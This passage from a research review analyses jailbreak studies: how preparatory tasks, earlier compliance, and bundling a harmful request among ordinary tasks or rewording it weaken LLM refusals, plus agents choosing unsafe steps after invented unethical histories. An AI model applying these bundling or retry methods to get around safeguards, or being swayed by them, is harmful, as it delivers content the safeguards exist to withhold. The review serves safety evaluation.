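Let *p*₀ be the rate with no preparation, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ the rates after each preparatory task alone. For translation, the model refuses 92.3% of documents with no preparation and 67.2% after a summary, so summary reduces refusals to 0.728 of their original level. Sentiment analysis reduces them to 0.730. If the two effects are independent, these fractions multiply, and refusals should fall to 92.3% × 0.728 × 0.730, or about 49.1%. The general formula for the expected task process rate is

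1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) / (1 − *p*₀)

| Later task | None | Summary only | Sentiment only | Both, expected | Both, observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classification | 22.7 | 36.6 | 38.1 | 49.2 | 59.8 | +10.6 |
| Summary | 34.4 | 35.9 | 47.6 | 48.8 | 58.8 | +10.0 |
| Case correction | 30.1 | 36.0 | 35.8 | 41.2 | 50.4 | +9.2 |
| No instruction | 32.1 | 30.9 | 30.4 | 29.2 | 36.8 | +7.6 |
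| Next sentence | 19.2 | 25.0 | 25.7 | 31.0 | 35.2 | +4.2 |
| Translation | 7.7 | 32.8 | 32.6 | 50.9 | 50.7 | −0.2 |
| Question answering | 30.4 | 33.3 | 33.8 | 36.6 | 33.3 | −3.3 |
| Sentiment analysis | 34.9 | 71.6 | 44.7 | 75.9 | 67.4 | −8.5 |

The observed rate is above the prediction for five tasks, level with it for translation and below it for two, so the effects often accumulate but don't consistently compound.

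The paper gives no error bars. Each rate comes from the same 1,000 documents, but treating the rates as independent samples gives a rough standard error of 2 to 3 points for the differences between them. The compounding is therefore probably real for topic classification and case correction, while the results for next-sentence prediction and question answering could be due to chance.

The paper gives two rates for a summary after a summary, 44.8% in the table of all task pairs and 35.9% in two other tables, so the summary row is less certain than it looks. The mismatch appears in both the preprint and the final conference version, and the other seven rates agree. The lower figure seems more likely to be right because a second request for a summary made only a small difference on the other sets of documents. The higher figure is also the 13B model's rate in the same experiment, so someone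 may have copied it from the wrong row. If 44.8% is right, the expected rate rises to 55.9% and most of the apparent compounding disappears.

The shortfall for sentiment analysis isn't quite a fair result either, because the last preparatory task was also sentiment analysis. The model got the same request twice in a row, and in the earlier experiment that repetition lowered the rate for most tasks.

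"Independent" could also mean that each preparatory task multiplies the odds of compliance instead of scaling down refusals. The expected rate for translation would then be about 74%, far above the 50.7% observed. Topic classification and case correction would still exceed their predicted rates of 55% and 42%. The result for those two tasks is therefore fairly robust, but whether translation matches independence exactly or falls well short of it depends on the definition.

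The model performs sentiment analysis on 35% of the documents when that task comes first, but on 72% when it follows a summary. A conversation with both tasks is therefore much more likely to contain an example of the model complying before the final request than one with sentiment analysis alone. The effects could plausibly compound this way, since the summary may make sentiment analysis a better preparation for the final request than it would be by itself.

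Fu and colleagues tested only this sequence, without reversing the order or trying a different pair. They didn't go beyond two tasks, so their suggestion that longer sequences would work even better is a guess. They also report no control in which a neutral exchange replaces one of the two preparatory tasks, so some of the gain from the second task could come from the extra turn.

### After a successful jailbreak

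In *Many-Turn Jailbreaking*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) studied the related question of whether a model that has complied with one harmful request will then answer others. They tested 14 open models and Claude 3 Sonnet, all from 2024 or earlier, using four automated jailbreak methods on 320 harmful questions. After each first turn, they asked ten unrelated harmful questions without a jailbreak, each in its own copy of the conversation.

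The models answered between 20% and 29% of the unrelated questions on average, depending on the first-turn method. Llama 2 7B answered 2% to 4%, while Zephyr, which has much weaker safeguards, answered 65% to 72%. Yang and colleagues didn't ask the same questions in fresh conversations, so Zephyr may answer most harmful questions whatever comes before them.

Their figures do allow a partial comparison, because they asked the follow-up questions whether or not the first attack had worked. One of the methods succeeded on 25.9% of first questions to Llama 2 7B. The model then answered 3.75% of all follow-ups, and the paper gives 1.56% as the proportion in which the first turn failed and the second succeeded. It isn't clear whether that is a share of all follow-ups or only of those after a failure. On either reading, the model answered follow-ups more often after a successful jailbreak (roughly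 8% to 10%) than after a failed one (about 2%).

That looks like real carry-over, although the first questions that succeeded may have differed in other ways from those that failed. The effect is also modest, since even after a successful jailbreak, Llama 2 still refused or failed to answer about nine out of ten unrelated questions. That is far from the "universally 'harmful' model" that Yang and colleagues suggest might result.

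Related follow-ups succeeded much more often. On average, the models gave harmful answers to 53% to 65% of them, while Llama 2 7B did so for 14% to 25%. These questions asked for more detail about the harmful answer the model had just given, so they resemble a second task on the same document more than a new request. Yang and colleagues asked them only after a successful first turn, so there is no comparison with failed attacks.

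In the same study, the share of questions that the models newly answered nearly doubled as the number of unrelated follow-ups per conversation rose from 10 to 200. This is largely an effect of extra attempts, because each question had about twenty times as many chances to succeed with 200 follow-ups. The paper also reports success rates of 67% to 80% for Llama 2 7B in the third to fifth turns, compared with 3.75% in the second. The later rates appear to cover only conversations in which the model had already answered the second question. Success rates in those conversations would be higher than average even if earlier answers had no effect on later ones.

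### Agents with an unsafe history

Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *History Anchors*, studied carry-over in much newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each of his 100 scenarios describes three unethical actions the model has supposedly taken, such as buying a leaked exam paper and studying from it. The model then chooses between two safe and two unsafe next steps. Because the model didn't take the earlier actions and only selects the next one from a list, the task is fairly different from processing harmful text.

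With a neutral instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 never chose an unsafe step, even with three bad actions in the history. When the instructions also told the model to stay consistent with its earlier strategy, the same four models chose an unsafe step in 91% to 98% of scenarios. Some other models chose unsafe steps without that added instruction. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so 76% of the time, though this fell to 47% when Rodríguez Salgado changed the order of the options.

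He also varied how many of the three earlier actions were unsafe, always with the consistency instruction. The results are the most direct recent evidence on whether a second unsafe action adds to the effect of the first. Gemini went from 4% with no unsafe actions to 100% with one, so a second could not raise the rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 44% with one and 98% with two. GPT-5.5 stayed at 3% or below with one and rose to 76% with two.

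If a second unsafe action had the same independent effect as the first, two would give Sonnet a rate of at most about 69% and GPT-5.5 at most about 6%. Both models far exceed this, so by the test applied to Llama 2 the effect compounds. A less worrying explanation is also possible, because the history always contains three actions, and a second unsafe one makes unsafe actions the majority. A model told to follow the strategy in its history could be following the more common kind of action, without its safeguards weakening step by step. Telling these explanations apart would require adding unsafe actions while keeping the number of safe ones fixed.

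The rates also vary between experiments. With three unsafe actions and the consistency instruction, Opus 4.7 chose an unsafe step 91% of the time in the main test but only about 70% in the test that varied the history, though the condition was nominally the same. Because of this gap, and because each scenario was a single call to the model, differences of 10 or 20 points between models are weak evidence that the models differ.

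*Jailbreak Context Lingers* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, September 2026), a study of agents, found little sign that a jailbreak's text has a lasting effect. The researchers gave eight open models 192 simulated office tasks, each with a legitimate job and an extra request for an unauthorised action, such as changing an aircraft's defect record before an engineer had signed it off. They paused each task partway through and continued it from the same point with either a neutral reminder or a warning to check for harm. The conversation contained a jailbreak text in half the runs and harmless filler of the same length in the other half.

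Wang and colleagues call an outcome "persistent unsafe" if the agent takes the unauthorised action after both the reminder and the warning. Their results for the eight models add up to 589 such outcomes in 3,052 pairs of runs with the jailbreak text and 607 in 3,052 with the filler. Only two models had more of these outcomes with the jailbreak text. The rate for Mistral Small was 13% with the jailbreak text and 2% with the filler, and for Gemma 3 it was 17% and 6%. Five models had fewer, including Qwen3.5-9B, with 23% and 35%, and Llama 3.1 had the same number with both.

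This isn't evidence about carry-over from one task to the next, despite the paper's title. The jailbreak text was part of the current task, and "cross-task" in the paper refers to predicting how an agent will behave on tasks left out of the analysis. Every action in the history up to the pause was authorised, so there was no earlier compliance that could have influenced the agents. None of these three newer studies includes the experiment that would match the Llama 2 results, in which a current agent performs one questionable task and then receives another.

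## What happens when ordinary tasks are added to a refused request in one prompt?

A user can put a harmful request and ordinary tasks in a single prompt. The model has then neither complied nor refused before it answers, so any effect must come from the prompt itself.

Researchers have combined harmful requests with harmless-looking instructions since at least 2023. *Prompt Packer* (2023) reports that this succeeded more than 83% of the time on GPT-4 and 91% on ChatGPT. In *SequentialBreak*, Saiem, Shanto and colleagues (2024) placed a harmful request among harmless prompts in a single query and reported high success rates on six models, including GPT-4o. In most of their templates, they also reworded the request to fit. In *Adjacent Words, Divergent Intents*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a safety filter is much less likely to catch a harmful task when a model handles it at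 the same time as a benign one. The October 2026 study by Tian and Tandon is more useful here because it varies the number of added tasks.

### Two to six tasks

Tian and Tandon took their 100 harmful requests from *JailbreakBench* (2024), a public test set that covers ten kinds of misuse, such as fraud and disinformation. From a research collection, they took 50 ordinary tasks, such as translating a sentence or extracting information from a text. For each harmful request, they drew 20 bundles of each size from two to six tasks, including the harmful request. An open model, Qwen3-32B, then wrote each bundle as a single query.

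The researchers sent the resulting 10,000 composed queries to seven small open models with about 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They also sent each of the 100 original requests once, unchanged. A classifier from HarmBench, another public test suite, judged whether each response carried out the original request, so a response that only translated the sentence did not count.

The main result is a cumulative attack success rate, the share of requests with at least one successful response so far. For Qwen3-4B, the rate was 3% for direct requests, 86% once the search included bundles of two tasks, and 96% once it included bundles of up to six. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a model of the same size trained differently after pretraining, the rate rose from 0% to 35% and then to 73%.

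The models' scores also moved closer together. On direct requests, Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 60%, Gemma-3-4B 19% and Qwen3-4B 3%. At the end of the search, they scored 99%, 96% and 96%. These scores don't establish that a few language exercises removed the differences in the models' safeguards.

First, so many attempts push almost any model's score towards 100%. A model that complies with 5% of attempts and one that complies with 50% would both score above 99% after a hundred independent attempts.

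Second, the Gemma model in this comparison is the pretrained version, which has had no instruction tuning or safety training. It left 4,718 responses blank, and it probably scored low on direct requests more because it failed to answer than because it refused. Its cumulative rate still rose by 77 points, so a rise of that size can evidently happen in a model with little refusal behaviour to weaken.

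### A hundred attempts against one

The next table shows each success rate and the number of attempts it is based on. The last row is a new estimate of what would have happened if all 100 bundles had contained only two tasks.

| Queries sent for each request | Attempts | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1 | 3% | 0% |
| Plus 20 bundles of two | 21 | 86% | 35% |
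| Plus 20 bundles of each size from three to six | 101 | 96% | 73% |
| *Predicted for the direct request plus 100 bundles of two* | 101 | over 99.9% | 88% |

The 3% success rate is for one attempt, while the 86% rate is for 21. If each bundled query had an independent 9.4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be about 86%, because 1 − (1 − 0.094)^20 is about 0.86. The success rate per attempt could therefore have risen only from 3% to roughly 9%.

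The average success rate per two-task attempt could also be larger, because some requests are surely easier than others and the cumulative rate doesn't count repeated successes on the same request. The true average must be at least 9% and may be well above that. The direct rate is uncertain too, because three successes in 100 fit a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 9%. A single two-task query to Qwen3-4B was probably more likely to succeed than a single direct request, but by an unknown margin.

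For the Instruct model, even that isn't clear. An average success rate of 2.1% per attempt is enough to give a 35% chance of at least one success in 20 tries. None of the 100 direct requests succeeded, but that might well happen even if the true rate over slightly different wordings were 2%.

The rise from two tasks to six is also weak evidence that the number of tasks matters. After 20 bundles of two, 65% of requests to the Instruct model had still not succeeded. If four more sets of 20 had each left 65% of the remaining requests unanswered, the final failure rate would have been 0.65^5, or about 12%. The larger bundles left 27%. This doesn't show that they worked less well, since the requests that survive the first 20 attempts are the harder ones. Tian and Tandon's theory averages the apparent harmfulness of the tasks in a bundle, which implies that more harmless tasks should hide the request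 better. But repeated tries at two tasks could easily have produced as large a rise.

Repeating the direct request, the control that Chouldechova and colleagues recommend, would have produced the same response each time, because the researchers ran the responding models without randomness. The attempts in this set-up differ only because each query has different tasks and wording. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) argues that a success rate over many attempts is meaningful only if the attempts are genuinely different. A fair control would therefore need either randomness in the responses or new wording for each attempt.

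Randomness alone can lead a model to comply with a request it refused when asked once. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, which refused all of them when asked once. When they sent each request 100 times at an ordinary randomness setting, an automated judge found at least one success for 50% of the requests, and an informal check by hand found about 42%. An average success rate of 0.7% per attempt is enough to produce the 50% figure.

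Chouldechova and colleagues reached 83% on the same model with only 50 attempts per request, though they used a very high randomness setting and many of their 160 requests were fairly innocuous. Llama 2 is an old model, so these figures don't predict what repetition would do to Qwen3-4B. They show that the rate can rise from near zero to 50% or more without an added task or any change to the request.

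### Rewording without an added task

A bundled query also differs from the direct request in its wording, because Qwen3-32B wrote it. Tian and Tandon did not include a condition in which the same model rewrites each request 20 times and adds nothing. Without it, their results can't separate the effects of rewording, retrying and bundling.

The researchers report one comparison that isolates the effect of wording. A smaller model, Qwen3-14B, wrote queries for the same 10,000 bundles, and the researchers sent these to three of the responding models. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the final success rate was 57% with Qwen3-14B's queries and 73% with Qwen3-32B's. The tasks and the number of attempts were identical, so the 16-point difference comes from how the queries were written. For the other two models the difference was one point, but both success rates were already 95% or more, so wording could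 make little difference.

The closest substitute for the missing control is an older experiment on the same 100 requests. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) reworded each request up to 20 times without adding a task. Success on GPT-4o rose from 1% to 88% according to one automated judge, or 65% according to another. By the first judge, a single rewording achieved 57%, so most of the gain came from the first rewording and the rest from further tries.

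Across the eight models in their main test, success rates after 20 rewordings ranged from 27% to 98%, as scored by the same judge. The 35% and 86% that Tian and Tandon obtained after 20 two-task bundles fall inside that range. The comparison is rough because the models and judges differ, but it means rewording and retrying could in principle account for gains of this size.

Nguyen and colleagues provide some evidence in the other direction. They also tested rewording alone, with up to 25 responses per request, on models including Qwen3-8B. Tian and Tandon's bundles succeeded against that model on 97% of requests. Rewording alone succeeded on 100% when any response without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but on only 4% according to a judge that looked for specific and convincing answers. If the stricter judge is right, rewording alone had almost no effect on this model, and the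 added tasks may have mattered a good deal. However, Qwen3-8B did its own rewording, while a model four times its size wrote the bundles. The two studies also used different requests and judges.

The number of tries also matters for rewording. In a test on Vicuna 7B, Nguyen and colleagues replaced five separate chains of rewording with one, which cut the maximum number of responses from 25 to five. The success rate fell from 64% to 16%. Part of that drop may come from having fewer starting points rather than fewer responses.

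The bundles can still do harm, since someone who wants one answer can send 20 queries and won't care whether the wording, the repetition or the added tasks produced it. But the cause matters for deciding whether stacking tasks is a distinct risk. The researchers could check whether the added tasks matter by running Qwen3-32B as a rewriter with no tasks to add. This would take little extra work, since it needs 20 queries per request and they already have the rest of the set-up.

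### False successes add up too

Tian and Tandon count a request as a success if the classifier flags any of up to 101 responses, so rare classifier errors can have a large effect. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 2% of unsuccessful responses, independently each time. It would then report a success for 33% of requests after 20 attempts and 87% after 100, even if no response had carried out the request. The reported figures for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 are 35% and 73%, so an error rate of about 2% could in theory explain the whole result for that model.

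The classifier is fairly good by ordinary standards, agreeing with human labels on 88% of responses in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026). But its false alarm rate varies with the kind of response. Results in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) imply that it flagged about 16% of harmless responses, while *JailbreakBench* reports a rate of 26.8%, largely because of 100 innocuous examples in its test set.

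*Escaping Alignment* (2026) gives a far more reassuring figure. It analyses four million responses from a small Qwen model, and people hand-labelled a sample of those that judges flagged. In that sample, people agreed that about 79% of the responses flagged by the HarmBench classifier were harmful. The classifier flagged only about 11,000 responses in total, so false alarms were roughly 0.06% of all responses. At that rate, 100 attempts at each request would produce a false success for about 6% of requests.

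The low figure probably reflects a large number of plain refusals, which are easy to judge. The classifier flagged none of the Instruct model's 100 direct responses in Tian and Tandon's study either. Responses to bundles are likely to be harder to judge, because a model can do the translation and discuss the harmful topic in general terms without fulfilling the original request. For example, the paper presents as a success one response to a request about evading plagiarism software, but the published excerpt is ordinary advice on paraphrasing. The true error rate for bundles probably lies between the extremes, but the paper has no human labels to narrow it down.

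*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows that this can change a conclusion. In one of its comparisons, an attack that relies on a very large number of attempts had the highest reported success rate of those tested, but the lowest after a correction for false alarms. (The paper's headline claim, that judges do little better than chance, comes from responses that another automated judge had already flagged. That leaves out most of the easy cases, so it overstates how often judges go wrong in general.)

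The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of relying on one. Tian and Tandon could do this without new queries, because they judged every response and did not stop at the first success. Classifier error is a minor worry if most of the requests they count as reached have five or ten flagged responses, but a serious worry if most have only one.

### How fully did the responses carry out the request?

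Tian and Tandon also measured how fully the models complied with the original request. Flow-Judge, a small language model designed for grading, scored every response from 0 to 1. A response that refuses the request or performs only the ordinary tasks should get 0, and full compliance should get 1. The table shows the average scores for six of the models.

| Model | Direct request | Two tasks | Six tasks |
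|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.233 | 0.106 | 0.061 |
| Gemma-3-4B, instruction-tuned | 0.135 | 0.114 | 0.112 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.128 | 0.090 | 0.068 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.108 | 0.087 | 0.057 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.105 | 0.092 | 0.076 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 0.098 | 0.063 | 0.068 |

The averages fall while the cumulative success rates rise because the success rate depends on the best of many responses and the average includes all of them. In an invented example, a model half-answers a direct request and scores 0.5, which the classifier counts as a failure. It then refuses 19 bundled versions and fully answers the twentieth. The request now counts as a success, but the average score drops from 0.5 to 0.05. As Tian and Tandon point out, a lower average therefore doesn't show that the successful responses were less complete.

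One advantage of the average for comparing direct and bundled requests is that extra attempts don't inflate it. On this measure, all six models did less of what the request asked when it came with an added task. The effect is clearest for Mistral, whose score more than halved with the first added task. Mistral already complied with most direct requests, so the extra task seems mainly to have interfered with its responses.

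For the models that usually refused, the scores are much harder to interpret. The classifier found no successes among the Instruct model's direct responses, yet their average score is 0.098. That average would require about 39 of the 100 responses to score one step above the minimum, or about ten to get full marks. Either Flow-Judge gives some credit to refusals, or some responses partly carried out the request without meeting the classifier's standard. Qwen3-4B's scores have the same problem, since its three direct successes can account for at most 0.03 of its 0.105 average.

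If refusals alone can score around 0.1, most of the bundle averages are no higher than what a model gets for refusing. Qwen3-4B's fall from 0.105 to 0.076 could then come from how the judge scores different kinds of failure. For example, the judge might give a polite refusal some credit but correctly give 0 to a response that performs only the translation. Each direct average is also based on 100 responses, compared with 2,000 for each bundle size. Mistral's fall from 0.233 to 0.061 is too large for these problems to explain easily.

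Length limits may explain part of the decline as bundles grow. Tian and Tandon capped each written query at 120 tokens and each response at 512. With six tasks, that leaves an average of 20 tokens to state each task and about 85 to answer it, so even a model that complied might not have had room for a full answer.

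## Why would added tasks weaken refusal?

A preparatory task made Llama 2 much more likely to translate a harmful document. Adding ordinary tasks to a refused request may also have made compliance more likely, although repeated attempts could account for much of that increase. Researchers have suggested four reasons why added tasks might weaken refusal. Safety training may not have covered such prompts, a model that has complied once may be more likely to comply again, harmless text may make the signs of harm less noticeable, or the extra tasks may compete with the training to refuse. More than one could be true, and the reasons could differ between a conversation and a single prompt.

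### Gaps in safety training

Fu and colleagues favour the explanation that models get plenty of practice at ordinary tasks but little safety training on harmful documents. A model might therefore learn to refuse questions about bombs without learning how to handle a document about them. If so, refusal should be weakest for the prompts that least resemble the safety data.

Fu and colleagues tested this by comparing documents of different lengths, because safety data tends to consist of short texts. They took the 1,000 longest, the 1,000 shortest and 1,000 random answers from those labelled harmful in BeaverTails. The longest documents had the highest task process rate on most tasks, but not on case correction or next-sentence prediction. They suggest that these two tasks seldom appear in instruction tuning. That may be so, although they took their task wordings from FLAN, an instruction-tuning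 collection.

Long answers also differ from short ones in content, and probably include more harmless explanation. To vary length while keeping the meaning nearly constant, Chu and colleagues repeated one hateful passage of about 100 tokens until it filled up to half of a model's maximum input. The harmful response rate for translation hardly changed on Gemma, Vicuna, GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 Turbo. It rose by at most 0.08 on Llama 2 and 0.21 on Llama 3, and only for inputs near the length limit. Length alone therefore seems to matter little, and the 2023 result is probably due more to what the long documents contained.

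Chu and colleagues also read 500 samples of safety data from hh-rlhf, a public collection of human preferences that Anthropic released in 2022, and found nothing resembling a request to translate harmful text. Such requests could still be present but rare, since finding none in 500 is compatible with a true share of up to about 0.6%. The review also can't show what data OpenAI or Google used to train GPT-5.2 or Gemini-3-Pro.

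A bigger difficulty is that Llama 2 refused translation more than any other task. If safety training had left out translation, the model should rarely have refused it. Differences in how much ordinary training the model had on each task might explain this, but Fu and colleagues could not measure those differences directly.

Another experiment by Chu and colleagues supports the explanation somewhat better. They asked models to write posts about a fictional character, using either the supplied hateful text alone or the text together with the model's own knowledge. Restricting the model to the supplied text raised the harmful response rate by 0.32 on GPT-4 Turbo, 0.23 on Vicuna, 0.13 on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.09 on Gemma. Llama 2 and Llama 3 produced no harmful posts either way. You would expect this pattern if safety training had mainly taught models not to reveal harmful knowledge of their own.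 However, a post that draws only on a hateful text will tend to be more hateful even if the model is no less likely to refuse.

Gaps in training could explain why refusal is weak for some tasks, but they don't explain very well why adding a task would weaken it further. A summary followed by a translation may be unfamiliar to the model, but a conversation that opens with a translation may be too, and opening that way usually made Llama 2 less likely to perform the next task.

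### Momentum from earlier compliance

If a model refuses less because it has just complied, a harmless first document should weaken refusal about as much as a harmful one, and an earlier refusal should strengthen it. Llama 2's behavior fits the second prediction. It refused most translation requests and then tended to refuse what followed.

Fu and colleagues tested the first prediction by keeping the preparatory document fixed. In every conversation, they asked the model to summarise this document, classify its sentiment, and then perform the measured task on a different document. For the fixed document, they tried the most toxic document in their collection, the least toxic one, and a harmless text from BeaverTails. The table gives task process rates as percentages, with averages calculated from the published rates for eight final tasks.

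| Document used for preparation | Translation, most toxic set | Average, most toxic set | Translation, least toxic set | Average, least toxic set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 | 8.3 | 19.0 | 26.8 |
| Same as the final document | 36.7 | 33.6 | 58.2 | 54.6 |
| Most toxic document | 39.6 | 36.2 | 62.1 | 56.7 |
| Least toxic document | 37.1 | 34.9 | 59.5 | 55.7 |
| Harmless text | 43.9 | 40.6 | 68.4 | 62.1 |

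The harmless text had the highest rate of the three fixed documents on every task except summary. Of the harmful documents, the most toxic did better than the least toxic on six of the eight tasks in each set, though the gap was usually small, averaging about one percentage point. The paper's claim that the least harmful document works best on all tasks is therefore nearly right if it refers to the harmless text, but wrong if it refers to the least toxic of the harmful documents.

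The experiment used only one document of each kind, so the harmless text's lead of four to seven points on average could come from its length or subject. The experiment does show that Llama 2 didn't need to process anything harmful first. This counts against the paper's initial hypothesis, "context contamination", in which responding to malicious material in one turn leads the model to do so again. Fu and colleagues suggest a kind of inertia instead.

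Inertia could also explain why using a harmless text worked better than using the same document throughout. For the most toxic documents, Llama 2 performed sentiment analysis after a summary only 68% of the time, so about a third of those conversations probably had a refusal just before the final request. With a harmless text, the model would presumably comply every time. But using a harmless document also adds harmless text to the conversation, so dilution would produce the same result.

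*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) gives a possible mechanism for momentum within a single response. The researchers found that safety training had mostly changed the first few tokens of a model's output. Given 330 harmful instructions, Llama 2 7B began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96% of the time. When the researchers supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the share of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%. Conversely, Llama 2's base model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers 69% of the time, but only 2% when its response had to begin with a particular apology and refusal.

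This could matter for bundled tasks, because a response that starts with the harmless translation has already begun without refusing. It is less relevant to conversations, since the model starts a new response each turn and can refuse then. The tested models are old, and later safety training may affect more than the start of a response.

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt that a model's own past compliance has a special effect. The researchers studied Crescendo, an attack that moves towards a harmful answer through a series of innocent-looking questions. They took five conversations in which the attack succeeded and used a classifier to estimate, from Llama 3 8B's internal activity, how harmful the model's representation of its final answer was. When they presented the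 whole history, including the model's replies, as a single user message, the classifier's readings were nearly identical and the model generally still complied.

If momentum came from the model treating the earlier replies as its own, this change should have made a difference. Preventing the model from using those replies at all made the final answer look more harmful in some conversations but had little effect in others. So earlier replies can matter, but perhaps only as text the model reads. Five conversations with one family of models aren't enough to settle this.

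Momentum also looks weak in some newer models. In the 2026 tests with invented histories of unethical actions, four leading models continued the pattern only when the instructions told them to stay consistent with it.

### A diluted harm signal

Tian and Tandon put dilution in mathematical form. Each task has a probability ε of being judged harmful, which they estimate with Llama Guard 3, a safety filter. For a bundle of *k* tasks, the estimated harm is the mean:

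*r* = (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε*ₖ*) / *k*

One request, about getting around plagiarism software, scores 0.9975 alone. Adding a grammar question that scores 0.00014 lowers the mean to (0.9975 + 0.00014) / 2, or about 0.50. With three harmless tasks instead of one, the mean is about 0.25. Because harmless tasks score close to zero, the mean is roughly the harmful task's score divided by the total number of tasks.

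The mean comes from assuming that the user really wants one task in the bundle, and that each task is equally likely to be that one. On that assumption, *r* is the chance that the user's real aim is harmful. But the model has to respond to the whole prompt. If it refuses whenever any part is harmful, the relevant number is the highest score, which stays at 0.9975 however many harmless tasks the user adds.

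A real model might not follow either rule. Tian and Tandon describe theirs as intentionally simple. They calculate its values from the separate tasks, not from the finished query or the responding model's internal activity.

Their experiment gives the averaging model little support. They set the target for successful hiding at a mean of 0.103, the value for a collection of 10% harmful and 90% harmless tasks. They calculated that a typical request would need a bundle of nearly ten tasks to reach that mean. They tested no more than six, and the largest rise in cumulative success came with two, when the mean was still about 0.50. This result doesn't refute averaging, because a model that refused only above 0.6 would behave this way. But the theory doesn't predict how many tasks it should take unless you know the model's threshold.

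Chu and colleagues provide more direct evidence about dilution. They used shortened versions of 94 hateful texts and asked six models to translate ten-passage inputs, varying how many passages were hateful. People labelled the outputs because automatic classifiers were unreliable on mixed text. The harmful response rate fell as the hateful share rose from 10% to 100%, by the amounts shown in the table.

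| Model | Fall in harmful response rate |
|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.49 |
| Llama 2 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.32 |
| Llama 3 | 0.29 |

The rates clearly fell overall in these four models, though not at every step. GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly changed because it translated almost everything. Vicuna produced fewer harmful translations when there was less hateful text, but this was because its output became erratic, not because it refused.

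In the length experiment, repeating a passage had little effect on Gemma and GPT-4 Turbo. This suggests that the difference in refusals came from the harmless text, not from the hateful passages in each input being copies of one text. It also means these models weren't refusing every input that contained a hateful passage.

In another test, each input had one hateful passage and four harmless ones. The harmful response rate varied with the position of the hateful passage. The average harm is the same in any order, so the models weren't simply averaging either.

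The clearest evidence against refusal depending simply on a prompt's average harm comes from varying the hateful material. Chu and colleagues compared several copies of one hateful text with the same number of different hateful texts, so the average harm was about the same in both conditions. With five passages, using different texts lowered GPT-4 Turbo's harmful response rate by 0.30. The rate also fell consistently on Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3.

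One possible reason is that each new text gives the model another chance to detect the problem. For example, if a model had a 20% chance of detecting any one hateful text, and the chances were independent, it would detect at least one of five different texts about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). Copies of a single text might add much less, since a model that misses the problem once may well miss it every time.

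Stacking can therefore strengthen refusal when the added material is also harmful, which may limit what a user gains by asking for many harmful things at once. However, these experiments used one translation task on a mixed document, so they are only indirect evidence about prompts that contain several tasks. All six models also date from before 2025.

### Competing demands

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which Tian and Tandon cite, describes how a model's training to follow instructions can conflict with its training to refuse. Added tasks could make this conflict worse. If a model refuses a whole bundle of six tasks, it leaves undone five harmless ones that it would normally do. But it could also do those five and decline only the harmful one.

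Added tasks might also weaken refusal by overloading the model. Jaroslawicz and colleagues (2025) studied how many instructions a model can follow at once and, according to Tian and Tandon, found that adherence can get worse as the number grows. If refusing harmful requests works like one more instruction, the model might fail to follow it, but it might just as easily fail to follow the harmful request. Overload also seems an unlikely explanation for the bundle results because the bundles contain only two to six tasks.

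In the most relevant experiment, Chu and colleagues told models to check the text for safety before translating it. With the check, the harmful response rate on the 94 hateful texts was below 0.05 for Gemma, Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it fell from 1.00 to 0.28. Telling the models to skip any check raised the rate by 0.23 on GPT-4 Turbo but made little difference to the others, which suggests that most of them weren't checking much to begin with.

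The safety check is an added task, so not every added task weakens refusal. The effect seems to depend on the kind of task. This fits the competing-demands explanation fairly well, since the check encourages refusal and a harmless translation encourages an answer.

Chu and colleagues interpret the result a little differently. They think the models often completed the translation without considering what the text was, which made them "unwitting accomplices". When a model did give a judgement, its action matched the judgement more than 93% of the time, which suggests that helpfulness seldom overrode an explicit judgement. The models often seem to have failed to use information available to them, which may not involve much of a conflict.

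All the texts in this test were hateful, so a model that refused everything after a safety check would have had a perfect score. The check greatly increased refusal, but the test did not measure how well it helped the models distinguish harmful text from harmless text.

### Harm and refusal inside the model

If dilution explains the weaker refusals, adding harmless tasks should make a model detect harm less strongly. If momentum or competing demands explain them, the model could detect harm just as strongly and still not refuse. Researchers can partly distinguish these cases by examining the model's internal activity.

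At each layer, a model represents the text as lists of numbers. Researchers average these numbers over many harmful prompts and subtract the average for harmless prompts. They call the difference a direction, and a new prompt's position along it measures the strength of the harm signal. They find a refusal direction in much the same way, by comparing refused prompts with answered ones.

Models represent harmfulness and refusal along different directions. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that activity at the end of the user's instruction reflects whether the request is harmful, while activity a few tokens later, at the end of the full input, reflects whether the model will refuse. Pushing the activity along the harm direction made models judge harmless requests to be harmful, whereas pushing it along the refusal direction mostly produced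 refusals without changing that judgement. For some jailbreaks, the harm signal stayed high while the refusal signal fell.

Part of the causal evidence is weaker than it looks. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that pushing along the harm direction reversed 33% of judgements in a Qwen model, but a similar effect in Llama 3.1 8B disappeared under a stricter control.

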